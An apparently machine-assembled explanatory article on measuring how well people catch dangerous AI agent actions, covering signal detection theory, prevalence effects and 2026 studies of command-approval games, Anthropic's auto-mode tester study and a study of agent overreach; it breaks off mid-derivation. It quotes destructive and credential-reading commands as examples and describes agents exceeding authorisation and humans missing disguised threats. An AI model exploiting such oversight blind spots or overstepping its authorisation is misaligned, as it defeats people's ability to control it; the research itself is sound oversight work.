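# Designing human-oversight experiments: how threat prevalence, time pressure and framing change measured detection rates

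## What a detection rate is and how to read one

A human-oversight experiment shows people a series of items, some of them dangerous, and counts how many of the dangerous ones they stop. Researchers have long run such experiments with airport baggage screeners and radiologists. In a newer version, a person approves or refuses actions proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands itself.

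scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced a one-minute browser game of this kind in 2026. The player supervises a coding agent and rules on its commands one at a time. Many are routine, such as `git status`, which reports the state of a software project. Others would do real damage: `rm -rf ~/` wipes the user's home directory, and `cat ~/.aws/credentials` displays the keys to a cloud account.

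The player here is the *overseer*, the person who decides whether each item may pass. An *item* here is a command, while in other studies it is an email, a bag or a scan. A *threat* is an item the overseer should stop, and every other item is *benign*. *Prevalence* is the share of threats among the items the overseer sees.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that the average player of its game missed one threat in three, a detection rate of about 66%, over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Threat prevalence in the game was about 34%, but the game's author points out that such threats are rare in everyday programming. Even within the game, 66% is hard to interpret without another number.

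### Four outcomes and two rates

Every decision ends in one of four ways.

| | The item is a threat | The item is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer stops it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The overseer lets it pass** | Miss | Correct pass |

The *detection rate*, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of threats. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of benign items. An overseer who reads nothing can score 100% on both rates by refusing every command, or 0% on both by approving every command.

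scalex.dev found that 35.2% of players in the game caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. The other 14% or so caught every threat but blocked more of the safe commands, and some of them blocked everything. Another 7% approved every prompt. The average detection rate of 66% combines all these players, and scalex.dev reports no overall false-alarm rate with it, only figures for some of the safe commands that players often blocked. For example, they blocked `rm -rf dist/`, an ordinary way of clearing old build output, 45% of the time.

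Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, does not solve the problem. If one command in a hundred is a threat, a person who approves every command is right 99% of the time without detecting any threats.

### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory is a way to interpret H and F together. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example by asking listeners whether a faint tone was present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses.

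A simple model represents how suspicious each command seems to the overseer as a single number. Threats mostly get higher numbers than benign commands, but both vary because some threats look innocent, some harmless commands look alarming, and the overseer's attention drifts. Plotting how often each number occurs for each type of command gives two overlapping bell curves, with the benign one on the left and the threat one on the right. The overseer picks a cut-off and stops every command above it. H and F are the shares of the area under the threat and benign curves, respectively, that lie to the right of the cut-off.

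In Stanislaw and Todorov's figure, both curves have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, with the benign curve centred on 0 and the threat curve on 2. A cut-off at 0.5 catches 93% of the threats but also stops 31% of the benign items. Moving the cut-off to the right lowers both percentages, and moving it to the left raises them. The only way to raise H and lower F together is to reduce the overlap between the curves, which means telling threats from benign items better.

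That leaves two things to measure. *Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the centres. A positive c belongs to someone reluctant to call an item a threat, a negative c to someone quick to do so. (Many papers call d′ "sensitivity". In medicine that word means the detection rate, so it pays to check which one an author has in mind.)

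Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to calculate both quantities using a function called z. On the standard bell curve, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Spreadsheets include this function, which is named NORMSINV in Excel.

The formulas follow from the picture. Put the centre of the benign curve at 0 and call the cut-off k. The share of benign items above k is F, which makes k equal to −z(F). The threat curve has its centre at d′, and the share of it above k is H, so d′ − k equals z(H). Substituting for k gives

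d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the curves is d′/2, and subtracting that from k gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer who stops 80% of threats and 10% of benign items has a d′ of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22, since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. This overseer tells threats from benign items fairly well and leans slightly towards letting items pass.

A colleague might stop 90% of threats and 20% of benign items. Their d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, again about 2.12, and their c is −0.22. A third person, stricter about what counts as a threat, might stop 60% of threats and 3% of benign items, which gives a c of about 0.8 and a d′ still close to 2.12. Measured by d′, the three are about equally skilled and differ only in how much evidence they require before they object, but their detection rates alone would make them look like a good, a very good and a poor overseer.

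Real overseers also move along this line. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) gave 31 certified airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. For half of the test, the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the other half, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded from the analysis ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. Among the others, detection of items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Eye-tracking showed no significant difference in how often they looked at the prohibited item, which suggests that they had changed how they made decisions rather than how they searched. Someone who saw only the detection rates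 could easily conclude that the instruction had made the screeners better at their job.

The same arithmetic shows how much the game's missing number matters. If a player with a detection rate of 66% wrongly blocks 5% of the benign commands, d′ is about 2.1. If the same player blocks 40% of them, d′ is below 0.7. (The gap is not peculiar to games: Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, with no false-alarm rate for those testers.)

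A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z, and short tests often produce such rates. The game averaged about ten decisions per play, which at 34% prevalence means three or four threats, so catching all of them is not very hard. A common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe as working reasonably well, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of threats and benign items before dividing. Four threats caught out of four then count as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, while a hundred out of a hundred count as 99.5%. The correction makes d′ computable, but with so few threats the result depends heavily on the correction.

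### The share of alarms that are real

H and F describe what the overseer does with threats and with benign items. Whoever has to deal with the stopped items faces the reverse question: given that the overseer raised an alarm, how likely is it that the item was a threat? Medicine calls this the positive predictive value. By Bayes' rule, with prevalence p,

share of alarms that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

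The numerator is the proportion of all items that are stopped threats. The denominator also includes stopped benign items. For the first overseer above, with H at 80% and F at 10%, a stream of 10,000 items gives the following results.

| Prevalence | Threats | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 34% | 3,400 | 2,720 | 660 | 80% |
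| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The overseer is the same in every row. At the game's prevalence, four in five alarms are real, but at 1% there are about twelve false alarms for every threat stopped. This is because the overseer wrongly flags a tenth of benign items, and at 1% prevalence nearly all items are benign.

At 1% prevalence, raising H from 80% to 100% lifts the share of alarms that are real only from 7.5% to about 9%, while keeping H at 80% and cutting F from 10% to 1% lifts it to about 45%. A false-alarm rate that looks acceptable in an experiment with many threats may therefore be unworkable in a job where threats are rare, and an overseer whose alarms are nearly always wrong has a reason to raise fewer of them. The best cut-off for raising an alarm depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of error is. The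 table uses the same H and F throughout to isolate the effect of prevalence, but real people's H and F may change when threats become rare.

### When the two curves differ in width

The claim that the three overseers above were equally skilled depends on both curves being normal (the standard bell shape) and having the same standard deviation. If the threat curve is wider than the benign one, d′ changes whenever the criterion moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same.

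For visual detection the evidence is mostly against equal widths. The baggage screeners' d′ for familiar items fell from 2.25 to 2.01 under the more suspicious instruction, as though they had become slightly worse. Sterchi and colleagues also computed a measure that allows for different widths:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the benign curve divided by that of the threat curve. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. With s set to 0.6, a value taken from earlier baggage studies, the screeners' d_a was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the suspicious one, a difference easily explained by chance. In a further experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, and the estimate of s from their ratings was about 0.54. One likely reason s is below 1 is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which spreads out the threat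 curve.

Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. On average, the spread was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the target was present as when it was absent. In their worked example, an observer with a true d_a of 1.18 gets a d′ of 1.33 with a strict cut-off and 0.67 with a lenient one. So d′ overstates the sensitivity of people who are cautious about objecting and understates it for people who object readily.

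With s at 0.6, d_a is about 1.95 for the earlier overseer with rates of 80% and 10%, and about 2.17 for the one with rates of 90% and 20%, so the second is the better judge after all. If rarer threats in an oversight experiment make people more reluctant to object, d′ can rise with no gain in skill, and a careless reader may report that low prevalence improved their judgement.

An experimenter cannot tell from a single pair of H and F whether the widths are equal. Testing this requires several cut-offs from the same people, obtained by asking for a confidence rating with each decision or by running several conditions. Miyoshi and colleagues show that response times can replace confidence ratings when collecting ratings is impractical. When a study has only one pair of rates, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s set to 0.5 alongside d′, but they warn against treating 0.5 as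 universal, especially for hard items or inexperienced screeners.

It is less clear whether the correction suits AI agents' commands. Threats in the game varied in difficulty. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones but 64.7% of the cases of `npm run analyze`, a familiar-looking script name that hid a data leak. But the benign commands also varied considerably, which would widen the curve for benign commands as well. It would be worth collecting confidence ratings in a study of such commands to find out.

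### What the designer can move

Prevalence, time and framing are design choices that can change H even with the same overseers and the same kinds of threat. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that prevalence is typically 50% in laboratory search tasks but well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People who meet few threats tend to demand more evidence before reporting one. Time covers both the seconds allowed for each decision and the length of the session. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to a shifting criterion. Framing is what the experimenter tells participants about the task, its purpose, the source of the items and the likelihood of threats. One such instruction produced the baggage screeners' eleven extra percentage points.

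## Recent studies of people approving an AI agent's actions

In two 2026 studies, people did nearly the same job but detected threats at very different rates. Players of the browser game stopped about two threats in three, while paid testers in a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, stopped fewer than one in seven. The study designs differed in almost every respect, so both need a close look before anyone compares the rates.

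### The one-minute game

Alex Wauters, posting as Wirbelwind in *Show HN* (2026), launched the game on 28 May on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Players lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after an error. Scalex.dev reports that about a third of runs ended with a negative score, even though players know from the start that some commands will be dangerous.

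How often players missed a threat depended on its type.

| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction of files or systems | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project, for example to read credentials | 35.0% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with an average miss rate of one in three, because nearly all the threats would have to come from the bottom two rows. The mismatch is probably because the table pools all decisions, while the headline figure averages over players. Someone who approved everything spent much of the minute frozen and made few decisions, but counted as much as any other player in the headline figure. The two averages can differ by several points, so a study should state which one it reports.

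Players could recognize three of the game's 37 threats only by reading the log of the agent's earlier steps, which was displayed just above the prompt. They missed these threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats of the same type. Many players probably judged the command without reading the log.

Performance varied widely, with 7% of players approving everything and about a third catching every threat. Wauters also lists three harmless housekeeping commands that players blocked between 43% and 59% of the time.

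Some of these "errors" are disagreements about what counts as a threat. The game treats reading one common configuration file as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. In the launch thread, several programmers objected that they keep nothing secret in that file and even publish it. Others do store credentials there, and the player can't tell which is the case. Wauters accepted that several commands were ambiguous and changed some of them after launch, including one benign command that got a safer wording. Wauters also announced that another benign command, which changes where software packages come from, would be reclassified as a threat, but the later write-up still lists it as benign, with 59% of players blocking it.

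The scoring changed as well. At launch, the quickest way to a high score was to refuse everything as fast as possible. One player reported scoring 6,711 points this way, while the top 5% of scores start at 2,800, according to scalex.dev. Wirbelwind made this strategy less rewarding the same day. Wauters began collecting statistics only some time after launch and does not report how many of the counted runs came before the change. Any earlier runs would raise the detection rate, because the scoring then rewarded refusing.

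A few people sent invented scores straight to the server, including one claiming 465 decisions in a minute, but these entries were too few to matter much among 409,000 decisions. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because the announcement described a game about permission fatigue and would have attracted people who already had views on the subject. At least one commenter played twice, so the 40,000 runs came from fewer than 40,000 people, and anyone who returned had already seen some of the answers. Other commenters had never used a coding agent on their own machine or did not know the programming tools in the game. Practice would raise the detection rate and unfamiliarity would probably lower it, but the published figures do not show the net effect.

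The game is therefore better evidence of which threats people miss when they are looking for threats than of how many they would stop at work.

### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

By default, Claude Code used to show a command and wait for the user's permission before running it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a model called a classifier makes most of these decisions by sorting actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. The announcement included an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

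Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. It calls them professional testers in its text and developers in a chart caption that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

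Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. But each tester faced only one threat, so the result doesn't show how the chance of noticing varied between testers. Perhaps 14% of them read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone had the same small chance of noticing, and those possibilities would call for different remedies.

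Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who worked through that many prompts may have differed from the others. The decline cannot explain most of the gap between this study and the game, because testers early in a session still missed more than four threats in five.

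Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. A human check behind an automatic one is most useful when the person catches what the machine misses, but in this experiment adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

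Without a false-alarm rate for the testers, nobody can tell how skilled they were. A detection rate of 13.6% implies a d′ of about 1.2 if they refused 1% of ordinary prompts, and about 0.8 if they refused 3%. If they refused 13.6%, d′ is zero, and they did no better than they would have by refusing prompts at random. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported both kinds of error for the company's classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use inside the company, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

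Another reason for caution is that the testers had little to lose. A tester who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment may have been careless, or may have reasoned that nothing there was worth protecting. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since a low human detection rate supports the product change announced in the same post. The figure may still be right, but outsiders cannot check how clear the danger was or repeat the experiment, because the post includes neither the commands nor the testers' instructions. Willison found it easy to believe that people stop paying attention to constant approval requests, but asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims in the same post about resistance to attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

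Anthropic's earlier post also advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. The tester study does not contradict that advice, because it measured what people do when nobody has told them that a prompt deserves careful review.

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

The August announcement also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading, which may well be true, but the percentage alone cannot establish it. With p, H and F as before,

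share of prompts approved = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

When threats are rare, the detection rate (H) barely affects the approval rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are threats and users refuse 300 prompts in total. If they refuse all 10 threats, the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 2.9% (290 of 9,990). If they refuse none of the threats, the detection rate is 0% and the false-alarm rate is 3.0% (300 of 9,990). Users approve 97% of prompts in both cases. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9%, so a higher approval rate does not necessarily mean worse oversight.

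People also refuse commands for reasons other than danger, such as the agent misunderstanding the task. The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

The announcement contrasts the 97% with how often users reject a plan that Claude Code proposes, which is 39% of the time. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. It does show that users are willing to say no, but a first plan that differs from what the user wanted is surely much more common than a dangerous command, so users would reject far more plans than commands even if they checked both equally carefully.

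*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people reviewed code written by AI agents, their approval rates rose by about nine percentage points over time. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have become better. The rise was similar for three agents, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than the code, but too few people had reviewed enough code from more than one agent to settle the question.

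In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced often approved at least one type of action without close review. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that many approvals involve little judgement, but the survey does not measure how many threats get through.

Anthropic came closer to measuring harm by examining real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the dangerous commands that users refused.

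### Supervising an assistant for a day

A smaller experiment from August 2026 does report both rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant handling email, travel and other errands. The analysis covers 113 of them, who all followed the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the scenario's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, for example by making a purchase nobody had requested. Treating the overreaching actions as threats gives a prevalence of 39%.

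In one condition, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, approving 96 of 238, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Those averages give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so the participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving actions.

Yan mentions no time limit, but participants spent only about eight seconds on each decision, not much more than the average of about six seconds that the game's clock allowed its players.

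Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant make an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight, and including that item lowered the overall blocking rate from 68% to 60%. Most people would probably consider such a call helpful, or at worst unnecessary. A study that counts it as a threat measures whether participants hold the assistant to the original request more than whether they prevent harm.

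Participants may also have approved the phone call because earlier questions had not alerted them to that kind of action. Before the simulated day began, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Several described unrequested purchases, public posts, deletions and looks at private data, which closely matched the other six overreaching actions, but none described an unrequested phone call. The questions may therefore have alerted participants to the kinds of action they went on to block. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the harmlessness of the call, but a questionnaire given before a detection task is likely to work partly as a warning.

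Yan was mainly interested in two alternatives to having people approve or deny every action. In one, a model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Seven of those ten were overreach. Participants were told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but they blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. In the other, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could allow a type of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When the assistant asked, they often said yes. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved or denied every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

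Yan preregistered the main analyses before collecting data, and the study is the only one of the three to report how often people stopped legitimate actions. But it was small, lasted about 11 minutes and didn't put participants' own money or data at risk.

### How the designs differ

The table sets Yan's per-action approval condition beside the other two studies.

| | scalex.dev | Anthropic | Yan |
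|---|---|---|---|
| People | Self-selected players | 1,053 paid testers | 34 paid participants without software backgrounds |
| Threats | 37 commands, from obvious to subtle | Commands that Anthropic judged clearly dangerous | Seven actions beyond the user's request |
| Prevalence | About 34% | One threat per session, under 2% in sessions with more than 50 prompts | 39% |
| Main activity | Judging commands | Working on a coding task | Judging actions |
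| Length | About 10 decisions in 60 seconds | Varied, with more than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 decisions in about 140 seconds |
| What people knew | Some commands would be dangerous | They were being evaluated, but not on what | They were supervising a new assistant |
| Response to errors | Lost points and a short freeze | None described | None, only a report of whether the action went ahead |
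| Detection rate | 66% | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| False-alarm rate | No overall figure | No figure for testers | 5.9% |

The gap between the first two detection rates may be wider than it looks. Players of the game caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands were about as easy to recognise, the fair comparison is between 88% and 14%.

Yet the testers may have been no worse than the players at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, the same proportion as in Claude Code's real use, and the players blocked 36% of benign commands, both groups would have a d′ of about 0.8. The whole difference between 66% and 13.6% would then come from how readily they objected. These false-alarm rates are assumptions, but nothing in either study rules them out.

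Several design differences could have made the players more willing to object. Unlike the testers, they knew that threats were coming. Threats were common in the game but very rare in the coding sessions, and people tend to miss more of what they seldom encounter. Judging commands was the players' only task, while each prompt interrupted the testers' other work. The game also penalized mistakes immediately. Any of these differences could matter a great deal, but the studies differed in all of them at once, as well as in their participants and commands, so comparing the two detection rates cannot isolate the effect of any one.

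Yan's result does not settle which feature matters most. Yan's study and the game had similar detection rates and high prevalence, which fits the idea that prevalence matters most. But both also used short sessions in which approving actions was the only task, and Yan's opening questions may have acted as a warning. To measure the effect of any one feature, an experimenter has to give the same items to similar people and change only that feature.

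## Choosing the share of threats

The browser game and Anthropic's study differed in too many ways to show how much the rarity of threats matters. For more than twenty years, psychologists have run experiments, mostly with pictures, that keep the task and the kinds of target the same and change only how often a target appears. People nearly always miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*.

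### Experiments that varied the prevalence

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The 1% condition took 2,000 pictures to show 20 tools.

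In a further test, the researchers mixed three types of target, which appeared on 44%, 10% and 1% of trials, so that about half the pictures contained a target. People missed 11%, 25% and 52% of them respectively. People can therefore miss a rare type of threat even when threats in general are common. A test that shows people many destructive commands and one disguised data leak may be a poor measure of how well they would detect data leaks if those were common.

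The effect also appears in other tasks. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) list studies that found it with letters, road hazards, baggage, mammograms and skin lesions. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) showed in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional training does not remove it.

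Few laboratories can test prevalences far below 1%, because a thousand items might contain only one threat. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials. Thirty of the game's 78 prohibited items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

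Rarity may not account for all of that gap. The researchers used an existing game and did not choose which items would be rare, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see anyway. Players also had little practice at recognising them. At work, rare threats are usually unfamiliar too, but an experimenter measuring the effect of rarity alone should first train people equally on every type of threat.

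Reviewing an agent's commands is more like checking emails than X-rays, because the overseer mostly has to read and interpret the item rather than find an object in a picture. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) simulated clerical work in which each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy again fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. However, each participant in the 1% condition met only three attacks, far too few to draw conclusions about an individual.

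Sarno and Neider (2021), who also studied emails, found that low prevalence lowered d′ itself, which greater caution alone would not explain.

### What the pooled experiments show

That drop in d′ is unusual. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They found no reliable change in d′ (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). For the criterion, g was −1.80 (−2.14 to −1.46), and the minus sign means that people were more reluctant to report a target at low prevalence.

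A g of −1.80 is very large. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence is more reluctant to object than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. But g is measured in standard deviations across people, so the figure does not mean that c rose by 1.80. If c has a standard deviation of 0.3, it would rise by 0.54, and overseers with a d′ of 2 who used to stop 84% of threats would stop about 68%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would stop about 54%. Predicting a detection rate from the meta-analysis therefore requires that standard deviation as well.

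The shift grew with the gap in prevalence, by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point. The gaps ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the implied shift is about 1.2 standard deviations larger at the widest gap than at the narrowest. The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because this feedback taught them how rare the targets were. It did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

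Time limits made no reliable difference either, but this is weak evidence that time pressure is harmless because, as Caruso and colleagues point out, experiments with strict deadlines tend to use simpler displays that suit quick answers.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the more likely cause. They also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they found. The direction of the effect still seems reliable, because they expect 95% of future studies to find a value between −3.50 and −0.10, and every value in that range indicates greater reluctance.

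Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and very few studies of any kind have gone below 1%. In real screening, prevalence is often below 1%. For example, Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the prevalence of breast cancer among women screened in North America at 0.3% to 0.4%.

Skill could also have fallen modestly while d′ stayed the same, because a stricter criterion inflates d′ when threats vary more than benign items do.

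### Why people miss rare threats

The most direct explanation is that people apply a stricter criterion. They examine the item and notice something odd, but need more convincing before they call it a threat. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes one account of this, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "harmless". When targets are rare, the person starts closer to "harmless", so they need less evidence to pass an item and more to stop it.

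False alarms should then fall as misses rise, and a figure in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* shows both changes in non-experts and radiologists. Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the opposite extreme in a simulated baggage search, with targets in 98% of trials. Their abstract, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reports that the criterion moved the other way and false alarms rose. People did not give the very frequent "yes" answers any faster, so the criterion can evidently move without a change in response speed.

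People can also miss a threat because their quitting threshold, which is how long they keep looking before deciding that nothing is wrong, has dropped. Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 2005 that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to stop sooner and sooner, until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target. Eye-tracking gives this some support. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) reports that many misses at low prevalence occur because the person never inspected the target.

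More time does not necessarily solve the problem, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others had tested ten years earlier, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. According to a guide by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, people often look at a rare target and still fail to identify it.

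Someone approving an agent's actions might quit early by reading only the first few words of a long command, or by ignoring the log above it. Skipping items altogether can lower d′ and raise c, even if nothing changes on the items that the overseer does read. For example, if an overseer with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% starts to approve a random fifth of items unread, the rates fall to 72% and 8%, d′ drops from 2.56 to 1.99, and c rises from 0 to 0.41. Similar skipping might explain the lower d′ in Sarno and Neider's emails, but that is a guess.

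People may also say "no" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 young adults looked for a tool among 3 to 18 photographed objects. A tool was present on 50%, 10% or 2% of trials, depending on the block. After each answer the picture disappeared and the next one followed, but half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

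| Prevalence | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When the researchers counted corrections, they no longer found a significant effect of prevalence. Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they must often have realised just after answering that they had seen a tool. Even people without the key tended to slow down after missing a tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were slips of action by people who had fallen into the rhythm of answering "no".

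In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe noted in 2010 that correction reduced the effect without eliminating it, even when people had been slowed down. One plausible reason for the difference is that someone who sees a hammer in a sparse picture knows it was a hammer and can correct a wrong answer, whereas someone who overlooks a dark shape in a crowded bag doesn't know there is anything to correct.

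Habit is also an unlikely explanation for misses in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on them. A later study, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), did find an effect. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but 12% when they read the same cases in one sitting where half the cases had cancer.

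Fleck and Mitroff's figures also show that c reveals little about the cause of a miss. For the group without the key, the average rates imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from 0.59 to 0.99 to 1.37. (These values are rough because false alarms were so rare, with only about a dozen in the 50% and 2% blocks combined.) By these measures, only the criterion changed, but the other group's corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips that had little to do with how much evidence people required.

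An experimenter can separate these causes by offering a correction key and recording answers before and after participants use it. Whether the headline rate should include corrections depends on the system the experiment imitates. If an agent runs a command as soon as someone approves it, recognising the danger a second later may not help.

### The best criterion for a given prevalence

Some increase in reluctance is exactly what a sensible overseer should show when threats are rare. Suppose that a command has suspiciousness x. Let L(x) be the height of the threat curve at x divided by the height of the benign curve, which is how many times more often a threat looks like this than a benign item does. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the command is a threat are

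odds = [p / (1 − p)] × L(x)

Stopping the command is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting it pass is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. This means that the odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, must exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging, the overseer should stop the command when L(x) is greater than

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

or, in logarithms,

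ln β = ln[(1 − p) / p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The bell curves turn β into a criterion. With a standard deviation of 1 and centres at 0 and d′, their heights at x are proportional to exp(−x²/2) for benign items and exp[−(x − d′)²/2] for threats. Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives

ln L(x) = d′ × (x − d′/2)

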